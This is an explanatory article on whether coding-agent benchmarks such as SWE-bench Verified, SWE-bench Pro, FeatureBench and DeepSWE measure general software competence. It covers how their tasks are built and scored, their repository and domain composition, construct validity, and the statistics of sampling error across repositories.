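# Domain diversity in coding-agent benchmarks: do build tools, databases and data libraries together measure general software competence?

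## What coding-agent benchmarks test, and what is in dispute

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a program that lets it read files, execute commands and edit code over many steps. Coding-agent benchmarks are sets of automatically marked programming tasks, and the best-known ones take their tasks from the history of real software projects. People often interpret a high score as a sign that a model is good at software work in general. Many designers now include tasks from several kinds of software, such as build tools, database engines, data libraries and testing frameworks. This variety seems to support that interpretation, but whether it does is disputed.

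*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this kind of test by turning 2,294 resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. Successors such as Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro likewise place an agent inside an existing project and require it to fix a real problem, according to the survey of the field in *ICAE-Bench* (2026).

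Scores have risen a long way since 2023, when the best model solved 4.8% of the original SWE-bench tasks, even when given the files that needed editing. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a newer model, lists Claude Opus 5 at 92.2% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has dropped that benchmark, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists faulty tests among the reasons. The benchmark's tasks are still the easiest place to see how this family of benchmarks works.

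### Repositories and scaffolds

A repository is the stored code, tests and history of one software project. On GitHub, the largest public host of repositories, a user who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in an "issue". A developer can propose a solution as a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. A "patch" is a file that contains the edits, listed as lines to remove and lines to add.

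The average SWE-bench task involves a project with about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The developers' own solution changes about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, prompts and retries that turn the text into actions. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's account of its own test runs, describes a fairly simple scaffold. The model takes one action at a time and sees the output before taking the next. It has one tool for running shell commands and two for editing files, and it can use up to two million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), not counting cached text. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project's history after the issue, because that history contains the human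 solution.

Some scaffolds are more elaborate than this, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of SWE-bench, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that changing the scaffold or other parts around the model can shift a score by about as much as moving to the next model generation. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. To compare models alone, the SWE-bench team runs them all in the same minimal loop with only a command shell.

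### How a task is built and scored

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, since a developer who edits the tests has probably added a check for the problem. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it, and if the software installed and ran without errors.

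The SWE-bench team publishes every task as a record with the same fields: the repository's name, the exact version of the code before the fix, the text of the issue, the developers' solution (the "gold patch"), the changes to the tests, and two lists of tests. The agent gets the issue text and the old code, but has no access to the gold patch or the new tests.

When the agent finishes, the benchmark applies its patch to the old code and runs both lists:

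- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. They check that the agent has solved the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check that the agent has not broken something else.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves, (1/M) Σ sⱼ, where M is the number of tasks and sⱼ is 1 for a resolved task and 0 otherwise. Agents behave somewhat randomly and can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a careful definition averages over repeated runs. Every task has the same weight, so a project that supplies half of the tasks has half of the weight in the score, however many other projects the benchmark includes.

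### A worked example: the username with a newline

One of the 500 Verified tasks comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue is a short bug report by Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django had two classes that checked whether a username was acceptable, and both used this pattern:

`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The brackets list the permitted characters, `^` marks the start of the text and `$` marks the end. In Python, though, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text, so a username followed by an invisible line break would pass validation. Grosse named the module that held the two classes and suggested `\A` and `\Z`, stricter markers for the start and end.

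*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarizes how two agents handled this. One agent first looked for a folder at `contrib/auth`, but the folder was at `django/contrib/auth`. It then found the file and changed the pattern in both classes. Its first two test scripts crashed because it had not configured Django's settings. A third script, which tried the patterns directly, worked, and the agent submitted its patch without running any of Django's own tests. The other agent compared the old and new patterns on sample usernames, made the same edit, and ran Django's existing authentication tests, all 494 of which passed.

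Neither agent could see the tests that would determine whether it succeeded. Debian's packaged copy of Django's *test_validators.py*, from after the fix, has a test for each of the two classes, and each test requires an error for a username that ends in a newline. An older Debian copy has the same two tests without that username. The extended tests fail with the old pattern, which raises no error, and pass with a correct fix. The file also tests behavior that already worked and must keep working, such as the check on minimum password length.

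Django's published fix differs slightly from the one the agents wrote, because it keeps `^` at the start of the pattern and changes only the end to `\Z`. A developer had confirmed on the ticket that `^` and `\A` do the same thing here. Tests of behaviour cannot distinguish the two versions. This is deliberate, since the benchmark should accept any change that works.

Other tasks have tests that reject good solutions. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user reported that the software ignored one of its options. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. The issue didn't mention a warning, so a good solution would fail. To remove such tasks, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each, and the review removed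 68.3% of them. Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows a patch for the algebra library SymPy that passed the benchmark's tests but did not raise an error that the developers' own solution correctly raises.

### Domain, task type and language

An application domain is the kind of software a repository contains. For example, Maven is a build tool that compiles Java projects and fetches the libraries they need, and SQLite is a database engine that stores tables and runs queries on them. Python programmers use the data library pandas to clean and analyse tables of data, and the testing framework pytest to find and run a project's tests and report the failures.

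Task type is distinct from domain. It is the kind of work the agent has to do, and a programmer can fix a bug, add a feature or speed up slow code in any of those four projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. A suite can cover a wide range of domains and still consist almost entirely of one type of task. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) examines which kinds of code changes contribute to a score.

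Tasks also vary in a third way, by programming language. All of the original SWE-bench is in Python, and Jimenez and colleagues hoped to extend it to "more programming languages and domains". Language and domain are distinct, but their effects are hard to separate in practice because database engines are often written in C or C++, while many popular data libraries are for Python users. If an agent does worse on database engines, the cause could be the domain or the language.

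Domain labels also have a weakness, because they describe the repository rather than the task. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) found that six of seven benchmarks report the name of the repository for each task, more than report any other attribute, so a reader can look up what kind of software it is. But the Django task above depends on a quirk of Python's pattern matching and could have come up just as easily in a build tool or a testing framework. Django also contains its own database layer and testing tools. The tasks may therefore vary less than the list of repositories suggests.

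### Three explanations of a high score

If a model does well on a suite that mixes all these domains, one explanation is general coding ability, meaning skill that carries over to repositories and domains that are new to the model. In the Django task, this would be knowing how `$` behaves, searching a large project sensibly, and trying another approach when a test script crashes.

Another is repository familiarity, which is what the model learned in training about a particular codebase's files, names and conventions. A model familiar with Django can go straight to the right folder and configure the settings a test script needs to run. Brand and Denain raise this concern about SWE-bench Verified, since its projects are popular and public and models have very likely trained on them. Contamination is a narrower and more serious version of the problem, in which the training data include the benchmark's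 tasks or their solutions. In the scikit-learn task, familiarity with the library would not give a model the exact wording of the warning, but a memory of the pull request would.

The remaining explanation is that models learn separate skills for each domain. Working on a database engine requires knowledge of transactions and query planning, and working on a build tool requires knowledge of how packages depend on each other. A model could learn each of these from many similar projects, without having seen the one in the benchmark, and still do poorly on a kind of software that the benchmark leaves out. Its overall score would then be an average over several skills and would do little to predict its performance in a new domain.

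The explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | (a) New repositories of similar difficulty | (b) A familiar repository with its names disguised | (c) Ranking of models from domain to domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General coding ability | Scores hold up, in old and new domains | Little change | Much the same order everywhere |
| Repository familiarity | Scores fall, even in domains the suite covers | Scores fall | Order depends on which repositories each model knows, and can change within a domain |
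| Separate domain skills | Scores hold up in domains the model has learned and fall in others | Little change | Order changes between domains but is stable within each |

None of these predictions is conclusive. Disguising names makes code harder to read, so some drop in (b) would occur even for a model with no memory of the project. A fair test therefore has to disguise unfamiliar code as well and compare the two drops. Familiarity with the code's structure might also survive a change of names. Stable rankings in (c) are even weaker evidence. If every developer trains on the same public code, all the models will be familiar with the same repositories and their order need not change. The order could also stay the same if the companies with the most data and computing power improve all domain skills at once.

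Nor do the explanations exclude one another. A simple way to write the mixture is

log-odds of success = g + s + f − b

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here g is the model's general ability, s is its extra skill in the task's domain, f is its familiarity with the repository, and b is the difficulty of the task. Real abilities need not add up so neatly, but the formula makes the problem visible: a resolve rate reflects the sum, and many combinations of g, s and f give the same sum. One model might solve 70% of the tasks in every repository. Another might solve 90% in the half of the suite that comes from projects it knows and 50% in the rest. Both score 70%.

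Telling them apart requires a change that affects only one term. Moving to a new repository in the same domain removes most of f but keeps s, while moving to one in a new domain removes both. If a model's score falls from 80% to 60% after a move to a new domain, the 20 points could be lost familiarity, missing domain skill or both. Even a model that passes every such test has shown general ability only at the kind of work in the tasks. Passing tests is evidence that a model can implement a change, as *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* points out, but does not by itself establish that it can design a system or review someone else's code.

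## Which software the benchmarks draw on, and why

SWE-bench Verified is now mostly of historical interest, but many later designers tried to improve on its composition. Its 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects. According to *SWE-Proof* (2026), which reuses the benchmark to test whether models can prove their fixes correct, the web framework Django supplies 231 tasks, the algebra library SymPy 75, the documentation generator Sphinx 44, the plotting library Matplotlib 34 and the machine-learning library scikit-learn 32. These five account for 83% of the tasks. The other 84 come from the astronomy library astropy (22), the labelled-array library xarray (22), the testing framework pytest (19), the code checker Pylint (10), the web-request library Requests (8), the plotting library seaborn (2) and the web framework Flask (1). Brand and Denain put the share of the five smallest projects at about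 8%, which matches these counts.

Web libraries and frameworks account for 48% of the tasks, scientific and data libraries for 37%, and developer tools for 15%. There is no database engine or build tool. The only testing framework is pytest, and an agent that failed all 19 pytest tasks would lose less than four points overall.

Grouping projects like this takes some judgement. *FEA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of feature requests that includes many of the same projects, gives each one a detailed topic and a broader category. Matplotlib's topic is visualisation, Pylint's is quality assurance and Sphinx's is text markup, but all three are in the broad category "Other". So two people could count quite different numbers of domains in the same list of repositories.

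### The newer suites

SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual turn past issues into tasks, as the original SWE-bench did, but draw on more projects. Pro uses 41 repositories, of which 11 are public, 12 are held out by its designers and 18 belong to companies, according to *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* by Berndt, Ralph and colleagues. Reported counts of its public tasks differ. *RealSWE* (2026) took 731 tasks from Pro, while *ContextWeaver* (2026) counts 642 in the public release, possibly because the benchmark now has a second version.

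*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks differently, by removing a working feature from a project and asking the agent to rebuild it. Of these suites, it comes closest to mixing build tools, data libraries and testing frameworks. It includes Meson, Hatch and setuptools, which build or package software, as well as pandas, xarray and pytest. However, it has no database engine, and eight of its 24 projects are for machine learning.

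*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is built from 200 complete programs, including the database engines SQLite and DuckDB, the PHP and Lua interpreters, the video tool FFmpeg and the search tool ripgrep. For each one, the agent receives the compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

Other designers have stopped relying on past issues and pay or recruit programmers to write new tasks, partly because old tasks turned out to be unreliable. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, stopped recommending the benchmark, and called for new tests built with experienced developers. That paper's own suite has 100 hand-written tasks. DeepSWE has 113, and the testing company Artificial Analysis has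 replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. That article describes DeepSWE's code as private, but its example comes from a public GitHub project, and Berndt and colleagues describe all 91 repositories as open source. For FrontierCode, the maintainers of well-known projects wrote tasks for their own code (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

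*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses real past changes, but only those that span two or more repositories. In one example, the login service oauth2-proxy and the network gateway Higress both mishandled cookies, and fixing only one would not have solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository | Languages | Kinds of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 42 | Python | Web frameworks, scientific and data libraries, developer tools |
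| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | 45 | Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript in the public part | Labels for the knowledge a task needs, such as databases or authentication |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 42 | 7 | 9 | Varied GitHub projects |
| FeatureBench | 200 | 24 | 8 | Python | Machine learning, scientific computing, visualisation, web frameworks, software engineering utilities |
| FrontierCode (June 2026) | 150 | 36 | 4 | Three times as many as SWE-bench Pro | "Flagship" projects, including a task queue and a chat platform |
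| ProgramBench | 200 | 200 | 1 | Mostly Rust, Go and C/C++ | Interpreters, databases, media and compression tools, developer tools |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 1.2 | 5 | Varied active open-source projects |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 87 | 1.1 | 11 | Compilers; systems, backend and networking; databases and storage; infrastructure |
| CrossSWE | 171 | 165 | About 2, because each task uses several | 13 | 20 technical domains |

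A benchmark can cover several languages but have few tasks in some of them. DeepSWE covers five languages, but *MemTrace* (2026) counts 35 DeepSWE tasks in TypeScript, 34 in Python, 34 in Go and only five each in JavaScript and Rust. ProgramBench has one Java project and one Haskell project.

### One task per project, and its price

The table shows a move from dozens of tasks per repository to about one. This reduces the error a single dominant project can cause and means an agent gains little from knowing any one codebase well. But it also makes measuring how well an agent does on a particular kind of software much harder.

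CrossSWE has 171 tasks in 20 domains, an average of eight or nine per domain, so solving one more task raises a domain's score by about 12 points. ExpertCrowd-SWE has only four areas of expertise, but scores for each area would still be imprecise. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculate 95% intervals of between 3.3 and 5.5 points either side of each model's overall score, and they advise readers not to make much of gaps under about five points. If the tasks were divided evenly, each area would have 25, and the intervals would roughly double, leaving most differences between leading models too small to distinguish from noise.

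With only one task per project, researchers also can't reliably tell whether a model does better on some projects than on others. With 231 Django tasks, easy and hard ones average out, so a researcher can check whether a model does unusually well on Django. If a model fails the only task from a project, the task may have been hard or the project unfamiliar, and there are no other results from that project to help determine which.

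Often only a benchmark's designers can group its tasks by domain and analyze the results, because they keep some or all of the tasks private. They do this to keep the solutions out of training data, which protects the overall score. Vrdoljak and colleagues have released 24 of their 100 tasks, and Lu and colleagues do not plan to publish any of FrontierCode's.

Tasks drawn from many repositories can also be concentrated in other ways, such as by author. Thirty-nine experts worked on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but all 100 tasks that survived checking and selection came from 17 of them, an average of almost six each. An author's preference for certain problems, or way of writing requests, may affect tasks in several projects.

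Automatic collection can broaden a benchmark by supplying many tasks from many projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages, or about nine per repository, but no person checks them. Checking by hand is slow. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. At that rate, a suite with 50 tasks in each of 20 domains would take at least 40,000 hours.

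Automatic collection also does not guarantee an even spread. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collects newer Python issues, with 85 tasks from Matplotlib and two from SymPy. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) includes many small projects with two or three tasks each.

Some designers deliberately chose fewer projects and longer tasks. SWE-EVO has 48 tasks from seven Python projects, and SWE-Milestone follows seven repositories through 98 graded stages. Both test how an agent copes as software changes over time, which requires staying with the same project.

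### Why designers want variety

Benchmark designers most often justify their choices by appealing to realism. SWE-bench Pro's designers wrote that it "more faithfully captures the complexity and diversity of real-world software development". Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, which announced a new version of the benchmark in October 2026, explains that the company added repositories and task categories "to better reflect the real distribution of coding work". Its examples, security patches and performance optimisations, are types of task rather than application domains, and "diversity" often has this looser meaning. When Lu and colleagues complained in June that existing benchmarks lacked diversity, the remedies they described were more languages, and tasks that did not come from single pull requests.

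Coverage is a second aim. Zhou and colleagues write that the range of projects in FeatureBench captures "a broad spectrum of real-world coding scenarios", and Chen and colleagues want to assess agents across "different development objectives, technical stacks, and language boundaries". Yang and colleagues emphasise a more practical advantage of ProgramBench, which is that it needs only a program that runs, so they can add new kinds of software without building special tools for each programming language.

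Developers may also overfit an agent to a few familiar projects, raising its score without making it better elsewhere. Adding repositories reduces this danger, but models may be just as familiar with the new ones if those are public too. SWE-bench Pro's held-out and company repositories address the problem more directly. Vrdoljak and colleagues class such private sets as a defence against contamination, and for their own suite they have experts write unpublished changes. They concede that the surrounding code is public and probably in the training data, so their suite tests problem solving in "familiar-looking code".

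Realism and coverage can conflict. Suppose half of all programming work were on websites. A realistic suite would then give half its tasks to web software, while a suite that aimed to cover 20 domains equally would give it 5%. If the aim is realism, Verified's 48% of web tasks might be about right. Its weakness would be that nearly all of them come from Django, when web developers use many other frameworks and languages. Defending a suite as realistic requires an estimate of how programmers divide their time, which a list of repositories cannot provide.

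None of these aims requires the designers to find out whether skill in one domain carries over to another.

### Filters that narrow the choice again

A project usually has to meet several practical requirements to enter a benchmark, and these exclude much of the variety that designers hope for.

One reason for choosing a project is its popularity. Zhou and colleagues chose widely downloaded Python packages, and Lu and colleagues recruited the maintainers of "flagship" projects, some of which have about 30,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). Popular projects are useful to test because many people depend on them, but they are also the most likely to appear in models' training data. ProgramBench includes less popular projects, with a median of 2,124 stars and a minimum of 202.

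Most suites also need good tests. Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench strongly favours small, isolated bugs because it requires edited tests, and that the human review behind SWE-bench Verified then removed requests with an unclear scope. Reviewers estimated that 91% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than an hour. FeatureBench can use any project whose tests run, whereas Commit0, an earlier benchmark, required test coverage above 90%. But Zhou and colleagues then kept only tasks with more than 100 lines to write, at least ten checks and test files created since May 2022, which reduced 3,825 candidate environments to 200 tasks.

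ProgramBench creates its own tests instead of using the developers' tests. An AI agent runs the original program with many different inputs and records its output, and these recordings become the tests. The benchmark can therefore include poorly tested projects, but only if they are standalone programs whose behaviour shows up in their output or in the files they create. This excludes data libraries such as pandas, which do nothing until another program calls them.

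The software also has to build and run in a container, a sealed package that holds the code and everything it depends on. ExpertCrowd-SWE's containers have about two processor cores, a fixed memory limit and no internet connection. A database can run inside the container, but a task that depends on a live cloud service or special equipment would be difficult to include.

Chen and colleagues are even stricter, requiring every project in a task to run in the same container. They then check that all the changes are necessary. In a task with two projects, the key tests must fail when neither project has the fix or only one does, and pass when both do. This is a good way to make sure that a task spans two projects, but it excludes joint work in which each change is useful separately.

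Licences also limit which software benchmarks use. A permissive licence lets others copy and redistribute code with few conditions, which makes a benchmark easier to publish. Of FeatureBench's 24 projects, 23 have a permissive licence (MIT, BSD or Apache), and Matplotlib has its own. SWE-bench, however, includes Pylint, which has the more restrictive GPL. Private code is much rarer, and SWE-bench Pro is unusual in including 18 company repositories. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid task authors to use code from employers or clients, and 99 of their 100 tasks are on public open-source projects. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on closed code, so excluding it leaves out much of the work that the benchmarks are supposed to represent.

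The Python suites also draw more on libraries than on finished applications. FeatureBench's tests call the agent's code directly, so the agent has to write functions that another program can import. All 12 projects in Verified are libraries, frameworks or tools for programmers. FrontierCode partly offsets this by including applications such as the chat platform Mattermost, and ProgramBench does so by using complete programs.

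Build tools, database engines, data libraries and testing frameworks are more alike than their labels suggest. Programmers write all four for other programmers, usually in public, with an issue tracker and automated tests. A company's payroll system or a car's control software would rarely meet these conditions. An agent that does well in all four domains may have learned how well-run open-source projects work, which may help less with other kinds of software.

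Since the filters favour similar projects, the suites also overlap. Eight of FeatureBench's 24 repositories are in SWE-bench too. OAuth2 Proxy appears in both ExpertCrowd-SWE and CrossSWE, ripgrep in both ProgramBench and SWE-Milestone, and scikit-learn in at least four suites. A model's results on several benchmarks are therefore not fully independent, because some of the codebases are the same even though the tasks differ.

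### What the benchmarks are supposed to measure

Berndt and colleagues began with how AI companies use benchmark scores. In October 2026 they went through the reports that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and found nine coding benchmarks. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appeared in all three reports. Claude's report also cited FrontierCode, FrontierSWE and three versions of SWE-bench (Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal). GPT-6's also cited FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, and Gemini's also cited FrontierSWE and Vibe Code Bench.

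Some benchmarks test much more than changing code in an existing repository. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks for an agent with a command line, and Vibe Code Bench requires agents to build complete web applications. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactorings. FrontierSWE's 34 tasks include scientific computing and AI research. SWE-bench Multimodal uses JavaScript libraries, such as those for diagrams and maps, and its tasks include images or videos.

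The researchers then looked at which "construct" each benchmark is supposed to measure. A construct is a quality that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or software engineering ability. One of the researchers read the original publications, with help from a language model, to find an explicit statement of the construct. Only the publications for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual had one, and both named software engineering capability. The researchers left FrontierSWE out of this part of the study because its announcement had too little information.

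For the other six, the researchers inferred a construct from the descriptions of the tasks:

- FrontierCode: coding
- SWE-Atlas: software engineering
- SWE-bench Pro: software development
- SWE-bench Multimodal: bug fixing
- Terminal-Bench: use of the command line
- Vibe Code Bench: web development

Only the last of these labels names a kind of software. The broader ones describe a wide range of work but rest on few measures. Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, and for five of those it is the only main measure. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also grade the quality of the work against written criteria, partly with a language model as judge. Vibe Code Bench counts how many of an application's workflows succeed, and a workflow succeeds if at least 90% of its steps work.

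Berndt and colleagues also checked what each benchmark records about its tasks. They again left out FrontierSWE, and they left out FrontierCode because its tasks are private. Repository names are the most common entry. Only four of the remaining seven benchmarks give the programming language, and only two give some measure of difficulty. Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need, while SWE-bench Pro marks some tasks as hard. Many benchmarks also sort tasks into categories, but each uses its own system. For example, SWE-Atlas sorts by type of work, while SWE-bench Pro has labels such as "database knowledge".

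SWE-bench Pro's labels are probably the most useful of these for studying domains because they describe the task itself, so a bug in Django's database layer could count as database work. But researchers could not easily combine these labels with SWE-Atlas's categories to get a larger sample, because the two systems classify different things.

The study is preliminary. It objects to treating a pass rate as a measure of software engineering in general without further evidence, but it does not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. Its inferred labels are interpretations, and the benchmark designers may never have defined or tested those constructs. The study also did not systematically check how each benchmark was validated, so designers may have done work that it does not mention.

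They describe several kinds of evidence that would help. Content validity concerns whether the tasks cover all the important parts of an ability, and a benchmark can improve on this by including more domains. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that they are distinct from measures of other abilities. Predictive validity means that scores predict something outside the test, such as how useful an agent is at work. A list of repositories can support only content validity, because the others depend on results. Berndt and colleagues plan to examine some of those results next, to see whether scores on different coding tasks reflect one underlying ability or several.

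## What a sample of repositories can support in theory

How far a benchmark score applies to software outside its repositories is a sampling problem, and statisticians worked out most of the theory long before coding agents existed. The answer depends on how the tasks are grouped and what the reader wants to conclude.

Tasks from one repository share a folder layout, coding conventions and a way of running tests. A model's familiarity with the project also affects its performance on all of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and 231 of the tasks are from Django. An agent that can configure Django's settings has an advantage on many of those 231. After 200 Django tasks, one more adds a little evidence about the agent's skill with Django and almost none about its skill with database engines.

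### These repositories, or software at large

Suppose an agent resolves 78% of the Verified tasks. One conclusion is that it would resolve about 78% of similar issues drawn from the same 12 projects in the same proportions. This treats the repositories as fixed. The claim covers only those projects, so it doesn't matter how unusual Django is. A broader conclusion is that the agent would resolve about 78% of such issues in software generally. Statisticians then call the repositories random, because the calculation treats them as a random draw from a population of thousands, and a different 12 would have given a different score.

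This distinction is central to generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and Robert Brennan later developed. In this theory, a "facet" is a kind of condition that could have been different, and the "universe" is the full set of acceptable conditions. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* uses the example of a writing test, where the facets are the essay prompts and the people who mark the essays. For coding agents, the facets include tasks, repositories and repeated runs. An agent's "universe score" is its average over the universe, and the theory is used to estimate how far the observed score might be from that average.

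*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, applies the theory to these models. It bases the choice between fixed and random on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. A researcher who wants to generalize to all competent models should treat the models in the study as random. The tutorial also notes that agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt supports conclusions only about that model and prompt. Likewise, running an agent ten times on the same 12 repositories makes the result for those 12 more reliable but gives no information about other repositories.

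A 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, AI 800-3, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two require different calculations, and evaluators often don't say which one they are estimating.

### The error in an average score

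A simple model shows how much the repositories matter. Write an agent's result on one task as

result = μ + a + e

where μ is its average over all software of the relevant kind, a is how much better or worse it does in this repository than on average, and e is everything specific to the task, including luck on that run. Assume that a varies between repositories with variance σ_R², that e varies between tasks with variance σ_T², and that all these deviations are independent of each other.

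The benchmark score is the average over M tasks. If repository r supplies a share wᵣ of the tasks, its deviation enters the average with weight wᵣ. Multiplying a quantity by wᵣ multiplies its variance by wᵣ², and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

error variance = σ_R² Σ wᵣ² + σ_T² / M

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. If the claim is only about these repositories, the first term drops out.

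If R repositories supply equal numbers of tasks, the sum of squared shares equals 1/R. The effective number of repositories is therefore 1 / Σ wᵣ², the number of equally represented repositories that would give the same error. This number is close to 1 when one repository supplies almost all the tasks. The same formula applies to any other grouping, such as by task author. ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks came from 17 authors, so its effective number of authors is at most 17, however many repositories it includes.

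Adding tasks from the same repositories in the same proportions reduces only the second term. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in which one language model judges another's answers. If judges disagree about which systems are better, only adding judges, not questions, reduces the resulting error. Repeating runs helps even less than adding tasks, because it averages out random variation between runs but not the differences between tasks.

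### A worked example

The following calculations use assumed values for illustration. The standard deviation between repositories is 0.10, so the agent's resolve rate is within 10 percentage points of its overall average in about two-thirds of repositories. The standard deviation between tasks is 0.40. These values are consistent with an agent that resolves about 78% of tasks when each task is scored as pass or fail.

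For SWE-bench Verified, the squared repository shares add up to 0.2584, of which Django accounts for 0.2134. The effective number of repositories is 1/0.2584, or about 3.9. The repository term is 0.01 × 0.2584 = 0.002584, and the task term is 0.16/500 = 0.00032. Their sum is 0.002904, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.054, or 5.4 points.

*Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold within a limited budget by using 100 of the Verified tasks, and it deliberately gave the smaller repositories more weight. Django supplies 33% of the sample, compared with 46% of the full set.

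The table also includes a hypothetical suite of 500 tasks spread evenly over 100 repositories, and DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 repositories. The calculation for DeepSWE assumes the most even split possible, in which 22 repositories supply two tasks each and the rest supply one.

| Suite | Effective repositories | Variance from repositories (squared points) | Variance from tasks (squared points) | Standard error, software at large | Standard error, these repositories only |
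|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 3.9 | 25.8 | 3.2 | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 100-task subset of Verified | 6.3 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 500 tasks, 100 equal repositories | 100 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE, 113 tasks | 81 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 3.9 points | 3.8 points |

On these assumptions, dropping four-fifths of Verified's tasks would hardly affect how precisely it measures performance on software at large. Adding unlimited new tasks from its 12 projects, in the same proportions, would not help much either, because the standard error could not fall below 5.1 points. DeepSWE has a smaller standard error with fewer than a quarter as many tasks. That error comes mostly from its small number of tasks, and it would rise only to about 4.4 points even if one repository supplied 23 tasks and the other 90 supplied one each.

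Which suite is more precise depends on the assumed variation between repositories. If its standard deviation were 5 points, the standard error would be 3.1 points for Verified and 3.8 for DeepSWE. If it were 20 points, the standard errors would be 10.3 and 4.4. The two suites are equally precise when the standard deviation is just under 7 points.

Weighting Verified's 12 repositories equally to correct its imbalance would raise the standard error slightly, to 5.5 points, because Flask's single task would count as much as all 231 of Django's. The best weights give more influence to repositories with more tasks, but much less than in proportion, and reduce the error to about 3.9 points. Statistical models that include both tasks and groups of tasks can estimate such weights from the data. NIST recommends considering a model of this general type, a generalized linear mixed model. In tests on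 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that this approach could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and more efficiently than simple averages.

### Estimating the error from real results

Evaluators can estimate standard errors from a benchmark's results without assuming values for the variances. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" and recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, whenever the questions come in related groups. This method assumes only that the groups were drawn independently, whereas the usual formula assumes that every question was.

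The calculation of a standard error clustered by repository subtracts the overall score from each task's result and adds up these differences within each repository. It then squares each repository's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. If the agent does unusually well on most tasks in a repository, the differences add up to a large total. If results within a repository are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel out, and the answer is close to the usual standard error.

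The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to real results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, which translates each of its 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Grouping matters only to the extent that results within a group are correlated. In the worked example, the correlation between two tasks from the same repository is only about 0.06, but the Django group is so big that Verified's error is still almost three times as large as the usual formula implies.

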